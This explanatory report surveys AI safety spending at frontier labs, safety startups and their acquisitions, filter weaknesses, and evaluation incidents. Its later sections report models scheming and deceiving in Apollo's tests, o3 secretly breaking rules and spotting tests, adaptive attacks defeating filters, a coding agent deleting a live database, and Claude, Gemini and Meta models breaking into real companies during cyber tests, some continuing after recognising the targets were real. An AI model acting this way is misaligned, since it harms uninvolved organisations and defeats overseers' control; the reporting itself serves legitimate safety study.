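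That objection is reasonable, because an engineer who makes a model invent fewer facts improves its safety even if her job title doesn't mention safety. But counting such work also lets a company describe almost any improvement as safety work. The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted much more narrowly and estimated that 30 of the field's 604 full-time technical safety researchers worked at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The companies could largely resolve the disagreement by publishing their own numbers and definitions.

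Anthropic reported that safety took 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express. This is far below the third of research budgets that some scientists have called for, but it could still be a large sum. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, says the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, 6 percent would be about $540 million. The true amount must be smaller because much of the computing serves customers. The sample week also may not have been typical.

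More computing power for safety has to come from customers or from the research that makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources, assuming an initial split of 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. In the scenario where the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 75 percent, shifting computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over 18 months.

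Taking the computing power from capability research also hurts customers, because they get better models later. In Gan's main example, this hurts them more than taking the power from customer service would, but it hurts them less when capability research uses more than about 64 percent of all computing power. In one developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the developer should take the extra power from capability research. But Gan's model includes only one developer, and a company with close rivals would find this cut the hardest to make.

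Safety makes up a larger share of the companies' published papers than of their staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined papers on generative AI by leading companies and universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (20 percent) and 438 of the universities' 3,140 (14 percent). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing and gave low priority to risks that arise after release.

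Counts like these depend on what qualifies as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) put safety's share of the papers accepted by AI conferences in 2025 at 6.4 percent, up from 0.5 percent in 2020. *Brainrot* (2026), which covered a different set of conferences and topics, put the 2025 share at about 12 percent. The companies' 20 percent also depends on how much capability research they publish. A company that stops publishing this research, to keep it from rivals, raises the share of safety in its papers without doing any more safety work. The absolute numbers are modest. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 papers on safe development from three leading developers between January 2022 and July 2024, or about ten a year from each.

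### How well companies kept their promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest, with 13.

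A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, but a company might have good security and sensibly say little about it. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them.

Every company in the study reported what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know. OpenAI had the highest overall score but got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot company, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Companies seem to keep promises most reliably when those promises also help them sell. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what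 any company did, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without them.

Companies also kept later promises unevenly. The group that promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks grew from 16 companies to 20, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

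In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. These grades are expert opinions, and several panel members campaign for stricter rules. But the gap between the best and worst companies is large, and all of them face commercial pressure, so differences in leadership and customers must also matter.

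### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira argued at the time that the company should stop building such systems.

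The promise was less generous than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 would be only 2.5 percent of its total by 2026 if that total doubled every year. According to Quartz, one person told reporters that the company never made clear whether the team would get 20 percent each year or 5 percent a year for four years.

The team does not seem to have received even the smaller amount. Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Nearly two years later, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Both reports rely heavily on insiders, some unnamed, and the same people may have spoken to both publications. OpenAI has not published figures that contradict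 them.

The team still produced research that outsiders would have found hard to do. In December 2023 it reported an experiment on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to train the far larger GPT-4, which outsiders could not have retrained in this way. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed much better than the small model and came close to GPT-3.5.

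Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he then moved to Anthropic. OpenAI transferred the remaining researchers to its main research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. Engineers are more likely to use a method if its inventor works beside them. But a safety team without its own budget has little protection when a product team wants the same chips.

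In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded another group, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged the company to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". A new promise of computing power for safety research would be worth more if outsiders could check it, but checking is difficult. Gan notes that computing power is fairly easy to measure, but that it is much harder to tell safety research from capability research.

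### Resignations, and the case for leaving

Several researchers who resigned in 2026 blamed commercial or competitive pressure. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and warned that it was designing its models to keep people using them rather than to benefit those people. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect from competition, according to The State of AI.

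NDTV Profit reports that Alex Turner, by contrast, left Google DeepMind because its defence agreements contained no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In 2026, the company's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who has often spoken about the dangers of AI, became chairman and handed the running of the company to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

Resignation letters are weak evidence of how a company usually behaves, since contented employees rarely write them. But the people who left had seen decisions that outsiders can't, and they came from more than one company. Some also gave up well-paid jobs, which makes their complaints more credible.

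The argument for leaving is that one person has more influence in a small organisation. In a large company, a researcher needs the agreement of managers and colleagues, and if she quit, the company could probably hire someone nearly as good. Rishub Jain's experience at Google DeepMind illustrates the difficulty of getting agreement. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that people and AI working together were only modestly better at spotting a model's faults than AI alone. His colleagues lost interest, but Jain thought they had barely begun, and he left the team. He has since left the company and helped to start Sampura Research, which has raised $6.5 million to continue the work. His colleagues may have been right to lose interest, and because Sampura is a non-profit, his case supports leaving a large company more than it supports starting a business.

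Anthropic is the best example of safety researchers leaving to start a firm. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products, according to Fortune. They could then set their own priorities, and they published methods and a safety framework that influenced other developers. But Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they also believed serious safety research requires frontier models. Building those models costs billions of dollars, which come from investors and customers. Anthropic now has the same commercial pressures as OpenAI, and Sharma and Coxon have since left Anthropic.

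The argument for staying is that a good idea inside a large developer can reach many people quickly. One person wrote most of the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. Olson cites this as a sign of how little the company invests in safety, but it also shows how much influence one employee can have, because the document affects Claude's conversations with all its users. Employees can also pressure a company collectively. Google DeepMind staff in London are trying to form a union, partly to have a say in how the company uses its technology.

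Whether a safety researcher should work inside a large AI company depends on the work. Studying a model before its release, or looking for mistakes in how a company trains its models, requires a job at the company or its permission. Researchers can develop methods on small open models almost anywhere, as the automated researchers' main experiments show, and they will be freer to publish their results outside the company. But a method doesn't protect anyone until a developer adopts it, which an outsider can't make happen and an insider may not manage either. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a researcher who joined the company for its access might find nobody there to act on her results.

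## The case for and against safety startups

A safety startup sells a safety method as a product to get developers or deployers to adopt it. Supporters also hope that investors will put far more money into safety than donors can. Critics expect buyers and investors to end up deciding what the startup works on.

### Trust, new ideas and revenue

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues in Transformer that people adopt a technology widely only once they trust it, and that safety creates this trust. His Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund invests in companies that hope to profit from providing that safety. One of them, Lucid Computing, makes technology that proves where an AI model is running. Another, Chimera Cybersecurity, defends small businesses against cyberattacks. Ralston says investors back such companies for the returns and will make wider adoption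 of AI possible as a side effect.

The weak point is the link between trust and safety. AI has spread quickly among people who know almost nothing about how developers test it, and if buyers couldn't tell a reassuring label from a real safeguard, the label would encourage them just as much. Ralston himself thinks profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence, and wants public investment and international cooperation for those.

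AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, is more interested in ideas that nobody is funding. In the comments on its *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a reader raised the problem of "inadequate equilibria", situations that many people can see are bad but that nobody gains by changing first. AE Studio replied that startups are often the way out, and gave electric cars as an example. An established carmaker that sold them would compete with its own petrol models, while a newcomer would not. Similarly, existing AI organisations may be unwilling to spend heavily on unusual approaches to alignment that will probably fail. Investors can back many such approaches, because one large success pays for the failures.

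That reasoning requires the successful startup to get paid. A driver pays for an electric car, but everyone can use a published alignment method for free. AE Studio suggests two partial remedies. A sponsor could promise to buy a solution if someone finds one, and founders could hold small stakes in one another's companies so that all gain when one succeeds. The first remedy would work, but the sponsor, rather than customers, would then decide which safety problems are worth solving.

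BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and runs a programme for founders, sees revenue as a check on whether work is useful. A company soon finds out if nobody buys its product, whereas a team funded by grants can spend years on the wrong problem. Selling a safety method also helps it spread, because executives who would never read a research paper know how to decide on a purchase. BlueDot compares AI to card payments, which pass through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, any of which can stop a fraud. An AI agent's action likewise passes through several companies' software before it has an effect.

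BlueDot adds that once companies can buy a safeguard, governments can require it. This is probably its best argument, and it fits the history of the seat belt, which Volvo sold years before any law required it.

BlueDot's argument about capital is less convincing. It points out that a lab called Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single funding round, about as much as some of the biggest donors to AI safety give away in a year. But Flapping Airplanes is trying to train models with less data, so the round shows that investors want to fund capability research. Revenue is also a limited check, because it only shows whether buyers want the product. A monitor that catches everyday mistakes but would miss a catastrophic one could sell well for years.

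### What has to carry over to later systems

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He wrote *The case for AGI safety products* as Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose stated in its charter alongside shareholders' returns. He thinks a safety business is worth starting only if what it learns from its product also makes far more capable systems safer. He means systems that could do a safety research project that would take a human expert six months or more, and he is less sure the argument holds for systems more capable than that.

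Hobbhahn's case depends on today's methods still working on later systems. He expects they will, because he thinks those systems will be scaled-up versions of current ones, with more training on longer tasks. He says anyone who believes safety depends mainly on a theoretical breakthrough should not accept his case.

The problems that customers pay to solve must also resemble the ones that worry safety researchers. Many firms will pay to stop a model leaking their private data, but far fewer will pay to find out whether an AI system inside a developer is secretly working against that developer. Hobbhahn thinks these problems mostly don't overlap, but that some methods help with both. A good interpretability tool could help researchers investigate either problem. A company that limits which files each account can open, to guard against thieves and dishonest staff, also limits what a misaligned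 model could do with one of those accounts.

Hobbhahn thinks the condition holds for evaluation tools, because software that writes, runs and analyses tests doesn't depend much on how a model works inside. Developers could adapt it to a new system much faster than they could build it from scratch. He also expects the condition to hold for computer security and for automated attacks that look for a model's weaknesses.

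His clearest case is AI agent monitoring, which Apollo now sells. Companies will run enormous numbers of agents and will want to know what the agents are doing. Even if future models stop reasoning in readable text, he expects their code and their messages to other software to stay readable for longer. A monitoring company with many customers would also see more failures than any laboratory could produce in tests. But he says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

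A monitor built for current agents may only partly carry over to more capable ones. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, the kind of accident that businesses will pay to prevent. A monitor trained on thousands of such accidents may still be poor at catching a more capable agent that knows about the monitor and is trying to evade it. The monitor's connections to the customer's systems and its power to block actions would still be useful, but its ability to recognise dangerous actions might not be.

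Theoretical work, such as the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason, does not meet the condition. No customer needs it, so a company doing it would have to switch to something that sells. Hobbhahn also thinks it is too hard to build products for AI governance, though consultants might help firms manage their risks. Other research could support a small consultancy, but not one that would ever grow enough to interest investors. He would leave such work to non-profits, or to larger organisations that can afford to lose money on it.

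Hobbhahn doesn't expect purely commercial founders to build safety products well or soon enough, even where a product would be profitable. They would wait for visible demand, which may come only after a disaster. He also expects automated safety research to become expensive, with room to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing in 2026 or 2027, and thinks investors could supply that money faster than donors.

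### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that customers buy things to make their own lives better, so a company that follows them may grow quickly while doing little for anyone else's safety. Suppose a grant would pay for 10 researchers who work only on risks from highly capable systems, while investors would pay for a company of 60. The company contributes more only if over a sixth of its work bears on those risks. If a quarter does, the company does the work of 15 such researchers, but if customers' requests bring that share down to a tenth, it does the work of 6, fewer than the grant would fund. Hobbhahn's condition addresses this objection, but only for companies that keep the share high.

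Hobbhahn describes how the share could fall. A company starts by selling safety tests to frontier developers, who then ask for capability tests and training environments, both of which pay better. Or the developers are too small a market, and the company moves to ordinary business software. Each step has a plausible excuse, such as that the extra income will fund more safety work later. Sometimes the excuse is true, and Hobbhahn admits he worries about fooling himself.

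A founder of Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, wrote in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* that he had also found it hard to identify important safety work with a large enough market outside cybersecurity and evaluations. His organisation had been moving towards non-profit status. A reader of Hobbhahn's post was less worried, noting that successful startups often change direction and that a company could sell whatever works first, then return to safety with more money and staff. This assumes that the investors and employees who join for the first product will want to switch to safety work.

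Companies also have reason to keep their findings secret. BlueDot replies that the realistic alternative to secret research is often no research. This is true if startups bring new people and money into the field, but not if they hire researchers who would otherwise have published their work at a non-profit. The usual ways of cashing out add to the incentive for secrecy. One reader of AE Studio's post expected most safety startups to aim for a sale to a large AI developer, and pointed out that this discourages them from publishing everything they find.

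Safer products could also speed up the race between developers. If businesses don't use AI more widely because it is unreliable, a good monitor removes that obstacle, and the developers earn more money to spend on capability. Hobbhahn replies that his monitors add very little to what hundreds of full-time capability researchers at the frontier developers already do. AE Studio makes a similar reply. One of its authors guessed in a comment that voluntary restraint slows capability progress by at most 5 percent while probably halving progress on safety.

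These replies deal with the research a startup might contribute, but the objection is mainly about demand, where it conflicts directly with Ralston's argument. If safety products create the trust that adoption needs, a successful safety industry will greatly increase what frontier developers earn, and the models of competition suggest that the prospect of higher earnings makes them rush. If the effect on adoption is small, the worry about racing disappears, along with much of Ralston's case. A supporter can still argue that the extra safety is worth the extra speed, though nobody has measured either.

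Defenders of startups also point out that grants distort research. Scientists try to please funders and win places at conferences, and a project that achieves nothing can end without anyone noticing. Non-profits also depend on few donors. The FTX Future Fund had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects when it collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. But safety funders usually want to reduce the same risks as the researchers, though they may misjudge how, while most customers aren't trying to reduce those risks at all. BlueDot concedes that a business can also do more damage than a wasted grant if it grows large while heading in the wrong direction.

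### OpenAI's path from non-profit to company

Critics of safety startups often cite OpenAI as a case of mission drift, in which an organisation moves away from its founding purpose under pressure from customers, investors or funders. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 so that it would not have to earn a financial return. They announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control to pay for computing power. The subsidiary's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above that would go to the non-profit.

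The cap did little to restrain the company. Someone who invested $10 million still gained from additional profit until the return reached $1 billion, and so wanted rapid growth as much as any other investor. But a cap does make extreme gambles less attractive. A 1 percent chance of a thousandfold return is worth 10 times the stake to an investor without a cap, but only the stake itself if returns are capped at 100 times. A commenter on the Coordinal founder's post therefore seems wrong to argue that the cap pushed OpenAI towards strategies that would return much more than 100 times the investment if they worked.

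The non-profit board's control also turned out to be weak. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

In 2025, investors agreed to a $40 billion funding deal that let them halve the total if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The company had planned to end the non-profit's control, but abandoned the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it removed the profit cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint directors. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the description of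 its mission in its tax filing for 2024.

The non-profit still has some influence over safety. Rob Wiblin explains in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that a committee of the foundation's board governs safety practices across all of OpenAI. The committee includes Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and thinks that building AI as fast as possible would carry a roughly even chance of an AI takeover. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026. That November, the company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and asked for shared standards so that careful developers would not fall behind.

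OpenAI's history is good evidence that investors can remove a legal restraint when a company needs their money. It is weaker evidence against starting as a for-profit, because OpenAI started as a charity. It gave up the non-profit form because its plans required far more computing power than donors would pay for.

### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's founders had seen the early part of this and built in more protection. Their company is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no shares can appoint a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Public benefit status adds little protection, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

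In the spring of 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it later launched Claude, the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI. By 2026 its growth depended on releasing new models rapidly, and it had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Commercial pressure is an obvious explanation for such a large change, though Anthropic's leaders may also have concluded that holding back achieved nothing once others were racing.

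Anthropic has sometimes put its principles ahead of sales. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, with a $200 million contract at stake. It also gave its Mythos model first to a small group of partners, who could use it to find and fix security flaws in software before attackers had similar tools. Both decisions may have helped its reputation with other customers, so they don't prove that its mission outweighs profit, but a company that had completely drifted from its mission would probably have taken the contract.

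One commenter in the discussion of the Coordinal founder's question claimed that every company started by safety-minded people had done more harm than good, then narrowed this to developers of general frontier models. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because these developers need billions of dollars and speed up the race by competing in it. A firm that sells monitoring software needs much less money and has less to gain from racing. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most successful startups in history, so their experience may be a poor guide to what would happen at a company with 30 employees. The more likely danger there is the slow change of customers and products that Hobbhahn describes.

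### Labs without products

Some new companies try to escape these pressures by not selling anything. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and a business model that protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted at the launch that nobody could tell how SSI would pay its bills or earn its investors a return. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in November 2025 how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that the company was focusing on research and that the answer "will reveal itself".

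Investors have still backed SSI. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, put its total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. That is more than $100 million per employee, if SSI still has the roughly 50 employees reported in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

Other labs have raised similar sums. Fortune (2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in its first round at a valuation of $5 billion. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, Etzioni (2026) counted 12 labs that had raised more than $29 billion between them and sold nothing. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that 29 labs had raised $23 billion and that fewer than 35 percent of them had a commercial product. The two lists must include different companies, since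 the shorter one has the larger total. Most of these labs don't claim safety as their main purpose, and some do start selling products. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model for broad use in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*).

Sutskever's case to Patel for staying out of the market was that companies selling products have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and that they spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and product features. SSI can put nearly everything into research, so he thought it was less far behind in computing power for research than its budget suggested. Patel objected that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever partly agreed,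 saying he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. When asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "maybe".

A lab without customers avoids the pressure to release too early, but it gives up the feedback that BlueDot considers a business's main advantage. Its investors are the only outside check. Nvidia decided to invest after seeing SSI's "closely guarded" research, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Neither the public nor other safety researchers can examine that research. Nvidia can judge technical work well, but it also makes the chips that SSI will need. SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

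SSI's freedom from commercial pressure may not last, either. Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to move towards a product, and one of them said a first model would appear within days. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, described SSI's output so far as "No model, no product, no paper" and put the chance of any public release or announcement in 2026 at 8 percent. SSI plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. If it succeeds, it will join the race with a very powerful system, and outsiders will have had little chance to check whether safety stayed ahead.

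### The cybersecurity comparison

Supporters of safety startups often point to cybersecurity, where private companies built a huge industry by protecting others. Ralston values it at $300 billion, without giving a source. The research firm Gartner estimates that organisations worldwide spent less, about $100 billion on information security in 2017 and $193 billion in 2024. Hobbhahn puts security at 5 to 10 percent of the information technology market and thinks AI safety could reach a similar share. On Gartner's figures, security's share is nearer 4 percent, but even 4 percent of spending on AI would far exceed what donors give to AI safety.

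It is much harder to say whether the money improved security. Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $16.6 billion in 2024, while spending on security roughly doubled. The products may still have worked, because criminals tricked many of the victims into sending money, which a company's security software cannot prevent, and people were doing far more online by 2024. Losses might have been much higher without the spending.

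There is also evidence of improvement. Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, found that intruders typically went unnoticed for 416 days in 2011 and for 11 days in 2024. Better detection is probably part of the reason, but many attackers now announce themselves by demanding a ransom, which would shorten the typical time even if detection had not improved.

Security products can also create new dangers. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a leading security firm, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The failure was so widespread because thousands of organisations had installed the same software. A popular AI monitor with access to its customers' systems could fail in the same way, or let an attacker into all of them.

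Regulation as well as customer demand helped the cybersecurity industry grow. From 2003, California required companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data, and other states followed, which made careless security embarrassing and expensive. Most of the customer demand also came after attacks had caused damage, and Hobbhahn thinks waiting that long would be too late for the worst AI risks.

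Evidence from banking suggests that who bears the loss can matter more than how much a company spends. According to the computer scientist Ross Anderson, American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was at fault, while British banks could leave the customer to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. Like the British banks, a business that buys a monitor for its AI agents will have less reason to spend well when the agents' mistakes mainly hurt someone else.

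## What safety companies have delivered

Several safety companies now have paying customers, published research and large sums from investors. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, and Gray Swan attacks models to find weaknesses and provides filters for them. Apollo Research tests models for deception and monitors AI agents, while Irregular tests how well models can hack. Most of the evidence that this work makes AI safer comes from the companies themselves or their partners.

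### Goodfire, Gray Swan and Apollo

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells interpretability tools and research to organisations that train or use AI. Its researchers look for patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, then use them to monitor the model or change how it behaves. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses such patterns to spot personal information in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, partly from Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

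Also in February 2026, Goodfire reported a way to make a model invent fewer facts. It trained detectors to recognise from the model's internal activity when a claim was probably false, and used their readings as rewards in training. By Goodfire's own measurement, a small open model trained this way was 58 percent less likely to invent facts when the detectors were still running alongside it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier found that detectors built with sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool behind Goodfire's first product, did worse than a much simpler method at recognising unfamiliar types of harmful request. Using a detector's readings as rewards may also teach the model to fool the detector, a problem OpenAI had with written reasoning.

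Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, attacks leading developers' models before release to find weaknesses. It also sells a filter and runs public contests with cash prizes. In a 2025 contest backed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, participants launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, about one in 30. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack successfully. Developers can use the results to fix their models, but the contest didn't measure how many weaknesses they fixed.

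Gray Swan's founders also helped invent "circuit breakers", a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. In 2024, they reported that it gave strong protection. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler of the Technical University of Munich, who had full access to the model's internals, then defeated it in every test. Most real attackers don't have that access, so the method may still be useful, but the founders had overestimated how robust it was.

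Apollo Research has the clearest evidence of changing what a developer did. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived too readily, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic released a later version after further training. That September, Apollo and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 model did so fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent, partly because the model recognised more often that it was being tested. Apollo was still a non-profit when it did this work, so the results are weak support for safety companies as businesses, and they are no evidence about the agent monitor it now sells.

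### The acquisitions

Large security firms have bought several makers of AI filters and testing tools, and OpenAI has bought one too.

| Company | Buyer | Announced | Reported price | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Not disclosed | Basis of Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | About $650 million | Part of the Prisma AIRS security platform |
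| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million | Part of Check Point's AI security products |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Not disclosed | Part of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents |

Robust Intelligence sold automated tests and a filter, Protect AI scanned models for hidden malicious code, and Lakera's filter blocked attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. SentinelOne, CrowdStrike and F5 bought similar companies in 2025.

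These purchases support BlueDot's claim that selling a safety method helps it spread. Cisco can offer AI protection to the many thousands of organisations that buy its network equipment, while a startup would have needed years to reach that many. But these products mainly protect the customer from attackers and data leaks, as the buyers' other products do. The prices are evidence that businesses value this protection, but much weaker evidence of demand for protecting anyone else. Promptfoo's sale raises a different concern, because companies had used its software to test models from many developers, and one of those developers now owns it.

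### How well filters work

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. A seller can improve either number by making the other worse, so a buyer needs to know both.

In 2025, CeSIA, a French non-profit, tested specialised filters on the market. The filters recognised some familiar attacks but missed many harmful requests, in some cases nearly all of those made directly. Asking a general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked much better. Deployers already have such a model, so they have less reason to buy a filter, though running the model on every message costs more.

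Detectors also raise false alarms. Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu wrote 339 harmless requests containing words that often appear in attacks. Several leading detectors judged only about 60 percent of them correctly, little better than random guessing.

Researchers led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran the most demanding test. They examined 12 published defences, including a free detector from Protect AI, and let the attackers adapt to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although their inventors had usually reported failure rates near zero. Filters can still stop careless misuse, which is much more common than an attack by experts. But a buyer can't judge from a detection rate measured on old attacks how well a filter will stop someone determined to get past it.

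### Irregular's tests

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, in Tel Aviv in 2023. Irregular says several frontier developers use its evaluation platform to measure the risks of their models. It raised $80 million in 2025, at a valuation that ComplexDiscovery gives as $450 million. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that the company has said it earns millions of dollars a year.

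In a typical test, a model must break into a simulated company and retrieve hidden information. The developer switches off the filters that normally block such requests to find out what the model could do in an attacker's hands. Frenkel explains in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that the task is sometimes impossible, and Irregular then scores the model on the techniques it tries. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it runs thousands of simulations before a release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to do so.

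In one test, the model helped a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented a name for the company without realising it matched a real web domain. Irregular had also set up the environment wrongly, so the models had internet access when they should not have.

In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

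In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it continued the attack after recognising that the system was real.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet and that publishing the package would then be wrong, but it convinced itself otherwise. In the last case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when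 it concluded that the company was real.

Other developers had similar accidents. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says this was separate from the Hugging Face attack, though Frenkel treats that attack as one of Irregular's tests. On 5 August, Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside service, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

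Google confirmed in September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, it guessed a password at one company and got into the other two with login details it had found in public online records. Google said that Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage, though it had already broken in by then. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had not announced the break-ins because it thought its safety checks had worked as intended.

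### Irregular's explanation

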